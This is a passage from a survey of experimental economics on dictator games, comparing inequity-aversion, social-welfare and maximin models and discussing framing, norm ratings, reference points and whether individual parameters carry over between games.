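The rich dictator in R gets 1 and 10 marks more than the other two people if she chooses the first option, and 7 and 8 marks more if she chooses the last. The first option therefore has the smaller average gap between her and the others, as well as the larger total payoff. Of the four motives, only maximin favors the last option, which raises the poorest person's payoff from 2 to 4 marks. Sixteen of the 30 students chose the last option and eight chose the first. This difference could be due to chance, and some students may have disliked the gap between the two recipients, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out.

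Game P removes maximin from the choice, because the dictator is the poorest person whichever option she picks. What Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts here is easy to work out by hand. Nobody is poorer than the dictator, so β plays no part, and her utility is 4 minus α times the average amount by which she is behind:

- First option: 4 − α(10 + 1)/2 = 4 − 5.5α
- Second option: 4 − α(7 + 2)/2 = 4 − 4.5α
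- Third option: 4 − α(4 + 3)/2 = 4 − 3.5α

The third option is best for anyone with an α above zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 70 percent of people fit this description, so at least 70 percent of students should have chosen it. Only 33.3 percent did, while 60 percent chose the option with the largest total and the largest average gap.

Changing how the dislike grows with each gap doesn't easily make the theory fit the results. If it grows with the square of the gap, the third option is best by a wider margin, and if it grows with the square root, the third option is still best. The first option is best only if the dictator is almost indifferent to whether a gap is 4 marks or 10. But Fehr and Schmidt need the dislike to grow more than proportionally with the gap to explain why many dictators give away some of their $10 but less than half.

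The ten students who chose the most equal option are a problem for the Charness–Rabin model, because a person with social-welfare preferences who puts any weight on the total should choose the first option. The ten may have disliked being behind, or they may have been competitive. Engelmann and Strobel suggest in their 2007 survey that the students may also have cared more about the second-poorest person than about the richest. Each mark that the second-poorest person gains in P costs the richest person 3 marks, so these students would have had to care at least three times as much about the second-poorest person's money.

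A further game combined the two tests by repeating the larger game where the rich person pays 8 marks and the poor one gains 2, but giving the dictator 9 marks instead of 12. With this change, ERC, Fehr and Schmidt's model and maximin all predict the heavy tax, and only efficiency favors no tax. Forty percent of the students chose no tax and 37 percent chose the heavy one. Cutting the dictator's payoff reversed ERC's prediction but hardly changed the students' choices.

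### Pooling the choices

Engelmann and Strobel ran a single regression on the 406 choices from the eleven games with role uncertainty. They scored each option as a weighted sum of its features and turned the scores into probabilities with the error formula that Charness and Rabin used. The table shows how much each feature multiplies the odds of an option when the other features stay the same. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from 1 if the feature had no effect.

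| Change in the option | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total is 1 mark higher | 1.23 | 0.012 |
| Lowest payoff is 1 mark higher | 1.49 | Below 0.001 |
| Dictator is 1 mark less behind, on average | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| Dictator is 1 mark less ahead, on average | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Dictator's share is 1 percentage point nearer a third | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Efficiency and maximin both matter, and the two parts of Fehr and Schmidt's model add nothing significant. When Engelmann and Strobel left out the lowest payoff, small gaps between payoffs seemed very important (odds ratio 1.35, p < 0.001). They concluded that Fehr and Schmidt's model had done well in the taxation games only because it makes the same predictions as maximin there.

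Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, disputed this regression. The *American Economic Review*, which had published Engelmann and Strobel's article, printed their criticism as a comment in 2006. They point out that four of the possible variables are linearly dependent, meaning that anyone who knows three of them can calculate the fourth. In a group of three,

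total = 3 × (dictator's payoff) + 2 × (average amount behind − average amount ahead).

In the first option of game P, for example, the dictator gets 4 and is behind by 5.5 on average, so the total is 3 × 4 + 2 × 5.5 = 23. A regression can't estimate separate effects for all four variables, so one must be left out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the dictator's own payoff. Fehr and colleagues report that if they leave out the amount ahead instead, neither the total nor the dictator's own payoff is significant. If they leave out the total, the dictator's own payoff and the amount behind are highly significant. They call the choice completely arbitrary and say one could equally well conclude that efficiency is irrelevant.

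They are right that the p-values for these variables depend on an arbitrary choice. But the regression fits the data equally well whichever variable is missing, and one set of estimates can be converted into another. If we replace the total using the equation above, Engelmann and Strobel's estimates imply that being 1 mark further behind on average multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 1.22. The amount behind therefore matters in this version, but its effect is the opposite of what inequity aversion predicts, since students tended to choose options in which others were further ahead of them. Being 1 mark further ahead multiplies the odds by about 0.81. In Charness and Rabin's notation, σ and ρ are both positive. The estimate for the lowest payoff is 1.49 in every version, so the evidence for maximin does not depend on which of the four variables is missing.

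Fehr and colleagues also object that the regression describes an average student who may not exist. In game P, the estimates in the table imply that 43 percent of students would choose the first option, 33 percent the second and 24 percent the third, but only 7 percent chose the second, and the rest were divided between the other two. Fehr and Schmidt had shown in 1999 that a minority who dislike inequality can have a large effect in games where people react to one another, so economists can't ignore inequity-averse people even if they are only a third of the population.

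### The same games with other people

The more famous objection was that Engelmann and Strobel's participants had chosen to study economics or business. Fehr and colleagues suspected that such people value efficiency more than others do.

The suspicion arose at the Institute for Advanced Study in Berlin, which hosts about 50 scholars a year from many fields. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports that 45 of them answered, without pay, the questions from two of the games. Only one of the fellows was an economist. In P, 20 percent chose the largest total and 60 percent chose the most equal payoffs, almost the reverse of the students' choices.

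Fehr and colleagues then ran the games with paid participants in Munich and Zurich. They told the dictators their role in advance, so role uncertainty could not affect the choices. The results for game P were as follows:

| Participants | Number | Largest total | Middle option | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Berlin (Engelmann and Strobel) | 30 | 60.0% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
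| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 57.8% | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53.5% | 15.5% | 31.0% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25.3% | 20.5% | 54.2% |
| Other students, Zurich | 36 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 32.7% | 15.4% | 51.9% |

The result for economics students held up well in two more cities. The other participants made the opposite choice about as often as the economics students made theirs. Among these others, students and bank employees who had never been to university chose similarly. The pattern was much the same in the game where the dictator gets 9 marks and a tax costs the rich person 4 marks for each mark the poor person gains. In that game, 66.1 percent of economics students in Munich and 26.5 percent of the others there chose the largest total.

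Pooling their samples, Fehr and colleagues estimate that economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose the most equal option. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Age made no noticeable difference. Neither did political attitude among the Zurich participants, who placed themselves on a left-right scale and said how they had voted.

These figures rule out the idea that hardly anyone dislikes inequality, though competitive people would also choose the most equal option in P. But the figures are far from what the inequity-aversion models predict. Of the 281 paid participants who did not study economics, 82 (29 percent) chose the largest total in P, although neither model gives anyone a reason to do so. Fehr and colleagues themselves say that this choice contradicts even general, nonlinear versions of inequity aversion.

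The new samples also fit poorly with maximin preferences. The poorest person can gain 2 marks in the other game and nothing in P, so people with these preferences should have chosen the most equal option more often in the other game. But the 245 people outside economics who played both games chose it 51 percent of the time there and 53 percent in P. The higher price of helping, 4 marks for each mark gained instead of 3, may have offset some of the effect.

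Fehr and colleagues had economics students play an ultimatum game first, expecting this to make them see one another as opponents. The share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in P and by 25 in the other game. Martin von der Twer could not replicate this in his 2005 master's thesis at Maastricht. According to Engelmann and Strobel, people who had first played an ultimatum game, an auction or a prisoner's dilemma chose the largest total slightly more often than people who had played nothing first.

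### Voting for equality

Bolton and Ockenfels, who had proposed ERC, also published a comment in 2006. In their experiment, three people voted on how all three would be paid, and the majority decided instead of a dictator. They could choose 13 each, a total of 39, or an unequal distribution, which always totalled 45. *Why Should Majority Voting Be Unfair?* (Breitmoser and Tan, 2017) lists the votes. The table shows how many people voted for the equal payoffs when they knew their role before voting, and how many did when they learned it only afterwards and had to say how they would vote in each role.

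| Unequal distribution | Voter's payoff in it | Voted for 13 each, role known | Voted for 13 each, role drawn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 13, 13 | 19 | 25% | 12% |
| | 13 | 48% | 17% |
| 27, 1, 17 | 27 | 33% | 25% |
| | 17 | 38% | 25% |
| | 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 27, 9, 9 | 27 | 21% | 17% |
| | 9 | 88% | 85% |

Among voters who knew their role, about 29 percent of those who would lose money from equality voted for it anyway, while only about one in eight of those who would lose money from the larger total payoff voted for that. In *The Behavioral Tradeoff between Efficiency and Equity when a Majority Rules*, an earlier version of their study, Bolton and Ockenfels (2004) put the attraction of equity over efficiency at about two to one, even though people who gave up money for efficiency gave up less on average than those who did so for equity.

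In the first distribution, one person gains 6 and nobody loses, yet 48 percent of the voters whose own payoff would not change voted against it. These votes are better evidence of inequity aversion than most of the others because the lowest payoff is 13 either way, so maximin can't explain them, though spite could. By comparison, 31 percent of Charness and Rabin's Berkeley dictators refused to give a recipient more when it cost them nothing.

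Engelmann and Strobel do not accept the two-to-one comparison. They argue that the voters could add only 6 to a total of 39, but could remove a great deal of inequality or raise the lowest payoff from 1 to 13. The voters could also make all three payoffs exactly equal, which no option in Engelmann and Strobel's own games allowed. Perfect equality may have a special appeal, since an experiment with ultimatum games had found more unfair offers, and fewer rejections, when an exactly equal split was replaced by a nearly equal one. A vote also has a lower expected cost than a dictator's decision, because it affects the outcome only if the other two people disagree.

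### Choosing before the roles are drawn

In the voting games, opposition to the free gain of 6 fell from 48 to 17 percent among unaffected voters when they did not yet know who would get it. Bolton and Ockenfels interpret this as a concern for fair procedures, meaning that people accept an unequal result more readily if everyone had the same chance of coming out ahead.

Engelmann and Strobel had tested their own procedure by assigning roles in advance in two games, with 90 students in each. The share choosing the largest total fell from 60 to 50 percent in P and from 40 to 33 percent in the larger tax game. With only 30 dictators per game, neither change was significant, but both were in the same direction, and Engelmann and Strobel grant in their survey that role uncertainty might make people care more about the total. Role uncertainty can't explain their results as a whole, because the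 economics students in Munich and Zurich knew their roles and chose the largest total in P about as often.

Picking the dictator after everyone has chosen seems to matter more when generosity costs the dictator money. In a 2006 experiment by Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy, dictators could share a sum with between 1 and 23 recipients. When the dictator was picked afterward, the typical participant kept close to an equal share. In a comparison where dictators knew their role and had $20 to share with five recipients, 83 percent kept at least three-quarters of the money. Part of the difference arises because any one choice was unlikely to count, which lowered the expected cost of a generous answer. That explanation doesn't apply to most of Engelmann and Strobel's games, because the dictator's payoff was fixed.

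Breitmoser and Tan later tried to predict these choices with a single theory. They assume that a person cares little about others until her own payoff reaches a reference point, and much more after that. For some people the reference point is the payoff they could expect before the roles were drawn, and for others it is the other person's payoff. They estimated the weights from their own bargaining experiment and then applied them to earlier games. On a scale where zero is a perfect prediction, the theory scored −286 in Engelmann and Strobel's games, compared with −445 for a mixture of selfish and inequity-averse people and −362 for the estimates from Charness and Rabin's paper.

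The comparison supports the theory less than it seems to. Breitmoser and Tan's version of Charness and Rabin's model has no term for the lowest payoff, and all the models they tested predicted that people would choose the largest total in R, where most students chose to help the poorest person. Their theory also predicts that 55 percent of unaffected voters will reject the free gain of 6 whether or not they know their role, so it doesn't explain why rejections fell to 17 percent.

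### Does studying economics make the difference?

Engelmann and Strobel replied in the same issue as the two comments and set out their position in a survey the following year. They accept that efficiency may matter less to people outside economics than their own results had suggested, but not that it is of minor importance to these people. They point to Charness and Rabin's Berkeley sessions, which supported social-welfare preferences without relying on economics students. This evidence is rather indirect, because a Berkeley dictator who chose (750, 400) over (400, 400) made nobody worse off, whereas a dictator who chooses the largest total in P leaves the second-poorest person with less than he could have had. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that a significant minority care about efficiency.

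Neither side knows whether economics courses teach students to value efficiency or attract people who already do. Engelmann and Strobel think only self-selection can explain their students' preferences, because the students were in their second or third week of classes. They suggest that further teaching may have strengthened the preference for efficiency among Fehr and colleagues' students. The results for P give little sign of this, since the third-semester students in Zurich chose the largest total slightly less often than the first-year students in Munich. The two groups may have differed in other ways, however.

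Gender complicates the comparison, because economics students are more often men. In von der Twer's thesis, 74 percent of men and 49 percent of women chose the largest total. Linda Kamas and Anne Preston had each participant make choices in ten three-person games in a 2006 study, which allowed them to classify about two-thirds of the participants by motive. Engelmann and Strobel's survey reports the proportions:

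| Participants | Inequity-averse | Social-welfare preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 20% | 36% |
| Business majors | 17% | 28% |
| Other majors | 35% | 20% |
| Women | 38% | 17% |
| Men | 10% | 38% |

The differences between majors run in the direction that Fehr and colleagues found. But most of the economics majors were men. Once Kamas and Preston controlled for gender, the only remaining difference was that business majors were less often inequity-averse, and it was only weakly significant. Gender can't explain the whole gap in Munich and Zurich, where the 25-point difference remained after Fehr and colleagues controlled for it.

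Even among the people whom Kamas and Preston classified as inequity-averse, about three-quarters made choices that no single version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula can fit, because some of their choices require α to be larger than β and others require it to be smaller.

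## Whether giving depends on more than the payoffs (since 2007)

All the models described so far define a dictator's utility over payoffs alone. They differ in how much weight she gives to the total, the poorest person or the gap, but they all imply that she will make the same choice whenever the payoffs on offer are the same. It shouldn't matter who held the money at the start or what the instructions call each option. If she likes (5, 5) best out of ten outcomes and the experimenter adds an eleventh that she likes less, she should still pick (5, 5).

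Since 2007 experimenters have found many dictators who don't behave this way.

### Letting dictators take money

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave each recipient $5 and each dictator $10. In the ordinary version, a dictator could pass on up to $5. In two other versions she could also take money from the recipient, up to $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. A fourth version had the same options as the one that allowed taking up to $5, but both people had first earned their money by handling mail for a charity for half an hour.

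| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take $1 from the recipient halved the share of dictators who gave. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that only 20 percent took the dollar.

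No fixed ρ and σ can produce this result. A dictator who gives g dollars leaves payoffs of (5 + g, 10 − g). She is ahead as long as g is below 2.50, so her utility in Charness and Rabin's model is

U = (1 − ρ)(10 − g) + ρ(5 + g) = 10 − 5ρ − (1 − 2ρ)g.

Taking a dollar means g = −1. If ρ is below one half, every dollar the dictator gives lowers her utility, so she gives nothing and takes the dollar if she can. If ρ is above one half, she gives at least $2.50 whether or not she can take, and σ affects only whether she gives more than that. The model therefore predicts that 71 percent of dictators will still give and the other 29 percent will take the dollar. Of the 46 dictators, 16 (35 percent) gave, about 9 took the dollar and about 21 did neither.

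Curved versions of the models, which can explain gifts of $3 out of $10, fail for a similar reason. A dictator with such preferences has a favorite gift and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. If her favorite is $1, she likes taking even less than giving nothing, so the option to take shouldn't stop her from giving $1. Mistakes don't explain the result either. In the error formula that Charness and Rabin used, an extra option draws choices from all the others in the same proportion. Since 17 of 24 dictators gave in the ordinary version, about 26 of the 37 who didn't take should have given something, but 16 did.

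Cox, List and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, argue that this comparison refutes the existing models but not every preference over payoffs. Someone could like taking a dollar best, giving a dollar second best and doing nothing least. She would then give in the ordinary version and take in the version that allowed it, without contradicting herself. But such preferences can't explain the 21 or so dictators who did neither. Anyone who prefers doing nothing when she could take should also prefer it when she can't, a requirement that economists call contraction. So at least 46 percent should have given nothing in the ordinary version, but only 29 percent did. With only 24 dictators in that version, the difference could be due to chance.

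The version with earned money is a cleaner test because its payoffs and options were identical to those in the other $5 version. Half the dictators in that other version took $4.50 or more. When people had earned the money, 66 percent neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything.

List's explanation is that the options affect what people think is expected of them. Keeping everything is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks moderate once she can take. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, had independently found that dictators became less generous when they could take, and suggested that giving may be a product of the experiment. Alexander Cappelen and four colleagues found in 2013 that the share of givers fell from 74 to 34 percent when taking was allowed.

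In the latest replication, *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) also test a possible remedy for dictators' sensitivity to small cues. They suspected that dictators react to these cues because the game is unfamiliar. They gave 144 dictators in Brno €15 each and their recipients €5 each. In half of the games, a random device decided whether the recipient took part. In the other half, the recipient decided, much as people choose whether to ask for help.

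| Recipient's entry | Dictator's options | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Give only | 64% | €1.27 |
| Random | Give or take | 42% | −€0.24 |
| Chosen | Give only | 50% | €1.67 |
| Chosen | Give or take | 43% | −€0.32 |

With random entry, the share of givers fell from 64 to 42 percent, a drop just short of significance (p = 0.057). When recipients chose to enter, the share fell by only 7 points, and Abraham and Krčál conclude that the game may measure altruism more stably in that case. The data support this weakly, because the difference between the two drops is not significant and the average transfer fell by more when recipients had chosen to enter (€1.99 compared with €1.51).

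### Dictators who would rather not know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked dictators to choose between (1, 6) and (5, 5), in dollars. A dictator prefers the equal payoffs if ρ is above 0.2, the same threshold as in Charness and Rabin's choice between (200, 700) and (600, 600). In each experiment, about three-quarters of dictators chose the equal payoffs.

In another version, the dictator could see that her options paid her $6 and $5 but could not see what they paid the recipient. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be $1 and $5, as before, or $5 and $1. She could find out which for free by clicking a button. A little over 40 percent of dictators didn't click. When the payoffs were in fact the original ones, fewer than half of the dictators chose the equal payoffs.

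A dictator with a fixed ρ above 0.2 should always click. With ρ = 0.4, for example, (1, 6) is worth 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 to her and (5, 5) is worth 5. If she takes the $6 without looking, she has an even chance of an outcome worth 1 less to her than the alternative, so the free information is worth 0.5 to her on average. A selfish dictator has no use for the information, but only about a quarter of dictators had chosen selfishly when they knew the payoffs. Some people seem to choose fairly when they can't avoid knowing that the alternative is unfair, but prefer not to know.

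Dana and colleagues also paired two dictators with one recipient, who got the low payoff only if both dictators chose the selfish option. Dictators chose it much more often than when deciding alone, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the experiments. The model can't explain this either. If the other dictator chooses equality, a dictator's own choice changes nothing, and if the other chooses selfishly, she faces the original decision. So a dictator who preferred equality when deciding alone never gains by switching to the selfish option.

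Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test with a double-blind procedure, in case the dictators had been worried about what the experimenter would think of them. Dictators still chose to remain ignorant and behaved less fairly.

Other dictators avoid the decision altogether. In a 2012 experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, a dictator could decline to play, keep the full $10 and leave the recipient unaware that there had been a game. This option added no new payoffs, since she could also have kept $10 by playing and giving nothing, yet it cut average giving by about half. Jason Dana and two colleagues had found in 2006 that some dictators would give up $1 to avoid the game. They took $9 and left the recipient nothing, when they could have played, kept $9 and given the recipient $1.

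### Measuring what people consider appropriate

Social norms are an easy explanation for these results after the fact, so Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, wanted to measure norms separately and then use them to predict choices.

They described a dictator's options to 199 people who would not play the game and asked them to rate each option from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." A rater earned a bonus if one of her ratings, picked at random, matched the most common answer in her session. This gave her a reason to report what she thought others would consider appropriate, whatever her own opinion. The researchers coded the four possible answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged the ratings.

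Some raters saw the standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. Others saw what Krupka and Weber call the bully game, in which each starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible payoffs are the same in both games.

| Payoffs | Rating in standard game | Rating in bully game |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| (1, 9) | −0.64 | −0.83 |
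| (2, 8) | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| (3, 7) | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| (4, 6) | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| (5, 5) | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters thought it worse to reach an unequal outcome by taking than by giving too little. The difference was largest for intermediate outcomes, where they judged taking $2 clearly inappropriate but giving $3 only slightly inappropriate.

The researchers then assumed that a dictator's utility from an action a is

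u(a) = β · π(a) + γ · N(a),

where π(a) is the money she gets, N(a) is the average rating, and β and γ are the weights she puts on them. (This β has nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's.) The recipient's payoff doesn't appear in the formula at all and matters only through the ratings.

In the bully game, all the outcomes that pay the dictator more than $5 are less appropriate than in the standard game, so more dictators should choose (5, 5). And those who do take money have less reason to stop short of taking everything, because stopping short improves the rating by less than it does in the standard game. Taking $2 instead of $5 raises it by 0.52, for example, whereas giving $3 instead of nothing raises it by 0.64. Krupka and Weber tested both predictions on 106 other students, who played one of the games for real money. Their best estimates were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Putting these into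 the error formula gives the following predictions:

| Recipient gets | Standard, predicted | Standard, actual | Bully, predicted | Bully, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The formula predicted the direction of the changes, which is impressive given that it has two weights and uses ratings from people who never played. But the shift toward equal payoffs was 18 points, more than twice the predicted 7. A model that uses only the payoffs predicts no shift.

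The weights imply that a dictator would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate (2γ/β). When Krupka and Weber collected ratings for Lazear's game and re-estimated the weights from its data, they got $5.68. Raters judged declining to play (−0.07) much less inappropriate than playing and keeping everything (−0.80), which explains why so many dictators declined. The estimate from List's data was only $2.67. Krupka and Weber describe the price of behaving appropriately as fairly constant at about $5, which the imprecise List estimate does not rule out but hardly supports.

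Later studies have largely supported these ratings. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating task with 751 Americans and again found that people consider taking worse than not giving. Only 3 of the 22 average ratings differed significantly from the originals, even though nearly half of the participants who did the task in its original form misunderstood it at first. Asking people directly how appropriate each action was, without the guessing game, produced a gap in ratings between the two games almost twice as large and predicted the 2013 choices slightly better.

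However, Huffman and colleagues did not rerun the dictator games, and the evidence on behavior is less consistent. Krupka and Weber's recipients ended up with $3.11 on average in the bully game, compared with $2.46 in the standard game. Capraro, Halpern and Perc list four other experiments that did not find more generosity when the money started with the recipient. List's question was different because he added options to take money, which made dictators less generous, whereas the bully game keeps the same payoffs and changes who owns the money at the start.

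### The name of an option

Valerio Capraro and David Rand tested in 2018 whether wording alone can change a choice between equality and efficiency. In their trade-off game, one person chooses between equal payoffs for three people and an unequal distribution with a larger total, much like the dictators in Engelmann and Strobel's games. When the instructions called the efficient option "more generous" and the equal one "less generous," people tended to choose the efficient option. When they called the equal option "more fair" and the efficient one "less fair," people tended to choose the equal option. Ben Tappin and Capraro also found such wording effects that year.

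The finding bears on Engelmann and Strobel's dispute with Fehr and colleagues over whether people prefer equality or efficiency. If a label can shift people's choices between the two, the proportion who choose the larger total depends partly on how the experimenter described the choice. Engelmann and Strobel printed the total beside each option, which may have drawn attention to it. But the printed totals can't explain why economics students chose differently from other people who saw the same instructions.

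Labels matter in the ordinary dictator game too. In 2019, Capraro and Andrea Vanzo compared six versions that differed only in the names of the actions, and found that fewer people were altruistic when the instructions called the generous action "boost" than when they called it "donate." Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that responders in an ultimatum game turn down low offers more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff."

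Capraro, Halpern and Perc conclude that economists should define preferences over descriptions as well as payoffs. They argue that changing the decision rule alone isn't enough, because any rule that uses only payoffs must give identical results for two games with identical payoffs, however the instructions describe them. This holds whether people maximise expected utility, minimise regret or make errors in their calculations. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people often tell the truth when a lie would pay them more, but choose differently between the same payoffs when no lie is involved.

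The argument is valid, but a theory in which any description can change utility is compatible with any result. To make predictions, it needs a way to score descriptions before the choices are known. Krupka and Weber's ratings do this for norms. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried to do it with sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a text is. They gave GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, 61 sets of dictator-game instructions from 12 articles and asked it to estimate how people in the country of the experiment would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

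From these scores the researchers calculated how much better generosity sounds than selfishness. If giving half scores 6, giving everything 5 and keeping everything 2, the difference is 6 − 2 = 4. If giving everything scores higher than giving half, they replace the score for giving half with the average of the two. They report that the difference helps explain how often people give, beyond what the payoffs explain. The idea is promising, but the test is rather rough because some articles had only a few versions to compare. GPT-4's training data may also have included the published results, in which case its scores would not be independent of the choices they are supposed to predict.

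### Reference points and fixed frames

Cox and colleagues offer a more conservative reply. They keep the usual theory of choice and add what they call a moral reference point, which depends on features of the game that an experimenter can observe. For each person it is

r = λP + (1 − λ)e,

where e is what the person has at the start, P is what she would get if the other person got the most the rules allow, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on P. The theory says that when the reference point moves in someone's favor, that person ends up with at least as much as before.

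P reflects the idea that people judge an outcome by what else was possible. If a dictator divides $10 and leaves the recipient $4, she looks generous when she could have left him nothing. If the rules guarantee him $4, the same split is the most selfish one she can choose. In List's experiment, the recipient always starts with $5, but his P is $5 in the ordinary version, $4 when the dictator can take $1, and $0 when she can take $5. Because his reference point falls each time, dictators should leave him less, and they did.

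The role of e comes from a 2014 experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues. Dictators in all five treatments could choose the same divisions of $20, but the treatments differed in how much of the money each player held at the start. Recipients ended up with an average of $4.05 when the dictator started with everything, then $5.01, $5.61 and $6.59 as the recipient's starting share rose, and $6.31 when the recipient started with everything. All the differences are significant except the one between the last two. According to Cox and colleagues, these results are inconsistent with any stable preference over payoffs, including the unusual kinds that List's results leave open.

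They also ran a new experiment with 306 dictators, in which the two payoffs always added up to $30. In one set of games, the dictator could end up with anything from $15 to $23. Dictators who started with $23 and could give kept $20.40 on average, and those who started with $15 and could take kept $19.80. A third group started with $15 and could give or take up to $8, which lowered the dictator's own P from $15 to $7. This group kept $19.10 on average.

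Each dictator made two decisions from the same set of games, so the researchers could compare each person's choices. Dictators kept $0.96, $0.64 and $0.23 more in the three sets of games when the reference point favored them. Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The differences are small, at most 3 percent of the money.

Comparisons between groups show larger effects. When dictators started with $11 and could take up to $8, 30 percent chose the even split, (15, 15). When they started with $23 and could give up to $8, only 5 percent did. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, or any other in which each dictator has a single favorite division, a dictator who chooses (15, 15) in one game should also choose it in the other.

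The reference-point theory is compatible with payoff models as long as the reference point doesn't change. Cox and colleagues require contraction only between games with the same reference point, and one of the utility functions they propose is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, with weights that depend on the reference point. On this view, ρ and σ describe people accurately when the starting money, the kind of options and the wording stay the same. Andreoni and Miller's experiment is good evidence for this, because their dictators always started with the tokens and could only give, and most of them chose consistently as the price of giving changed.

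It is hard to say in advance what changes the frame. Calling a gift a "boost" changes neither the starting money nor the lowest possible payoff, so Cox and colleagues' reference point stays the same and their theory predicts no effect. It also predicts no effect from hiding the recipient's payoffs behind a button or letting the dictator decline to play. Krupka and Weber's ratings can cover these cases, but experimenters have to collect new ratings for every game rather than calculate them from the payoffs.

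## Whether a person's parameters carry over from one game to another (2008–2011)

Even if ρ and σ describe dictators accurately while the frame stays the same, they may not describe how the same people behave in other games. Suppose 40 out of 100 people give half their money as dictators, and 40 of the same 100 later pay into a common pot. A model in which 40 percent of people dislike being ahead fits both results exactly. But if behavior in the two games were unrelated, only about 16 people would do both, and a person's choice as dictator wouldn't help to predict whether she would pay into the pot. The weights ρ and σ, like Fehr and Schmidt's β and α, are traits of a person only if her values in one game predict what she does in another.

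Most of the experiments described so far can't test whether a person's parameters carry over from one game to another. Andreoni and Miller's dictators were consistent, but they played versions of a single game. Fehr and Schmidt applied one distribution of α and β to several different games, but each game had different participants. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011), Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had the same people play four games.

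### Measuring α and β for each person

Blanco and colleagues ran their sessions in 2005 at Royal Holloway, near London, with 72 people, none of them economists. Everyone played every game once in every role and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. The experimenters then paid out one game chosen at random.

In the ultimatum game, each participant stated which whole-pound offers from a £20 sum she would accept. Suppose the lowest offer she accepts is £6, so she rejects £5. Blanco and colleagues assume that she would be indifferent at £5.50. That offer would put her £9 behind the proposer, while rejecting it would give her a utility of zero, so

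5.5 − 9α = 0, and α = 0.61.

An ordinary dictator game can't measure β this precisely, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a gift reveals only whether β is above one half. Blanco and colleagues therefore gave each dictator 21 choices between (0, 20) and an equal split, which ranged from (0, 0) to (20, 20) in steps of £1. Suppose she keeps the £20 until the equal split reaches (12, 12). She should then be indifferent at about (11.5, 11.5). Keeping everything puts her £20 ahead, so

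20 − 20β = 11.5, and β = 0.425.

The researchers left out eleven people who switched back and forth in ways that fit no single value. Among the other 61, the values of α were spread much as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The values of β were higher than they had assumed, with 56 percent of people at 0.5 or above instead of 40 percent.

The two parameters were unrelated, however, with a correlation of −0.03. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed a perfect positive correlation. They had also required α to be at least as large as β, but it was smaller for 23 of the 61 people.

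### Predictions for the group and for its members

Blanco and colleagues then used each person's α and β to predict her other choices. In the public good game, two players had £10 each, and every pound either contributed paid 70p to each of them. If a player expects the other to contribute, each pound she holds back gains her 30p but also puts her a pound ahead, so she should hold back if her β is below 0.3.

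In the prisoner's dilemma, both players got £14 if they cooperated and £10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, she got £7 and the other got £17. One player moved first. If she cooperated, the second mover could cooperate and get £14 or defect and get £17. Defecting has a utility of 17 − 10β, so he should cooperate if his β is above 0.3. If the first mover knows how many people have such a β, she should cooperate when her α is below 0.52.

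| Choice | Parameter that favors it | People with that parameter | People who made the choice | Share among those with the parameter | Share among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute to the public good | β > 0.3 | 41 | 44 | 76% | 65% |
| Cooperate when moving first | α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate after the other has cooperated | β > 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

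(The row on ultimatum offers leaves out two people who offered more than half.)

In the first three rows, the model predicts roughly the right number of people, and chance could account for the differences. But it is poor at predicting which people. For instance, 20 people had a β too low for them to contribute to the public good, according to the model, and 17 contributed nothing, but only seven were in both groups. In these rows, none of the gaps between the last two columns is statistically significant.

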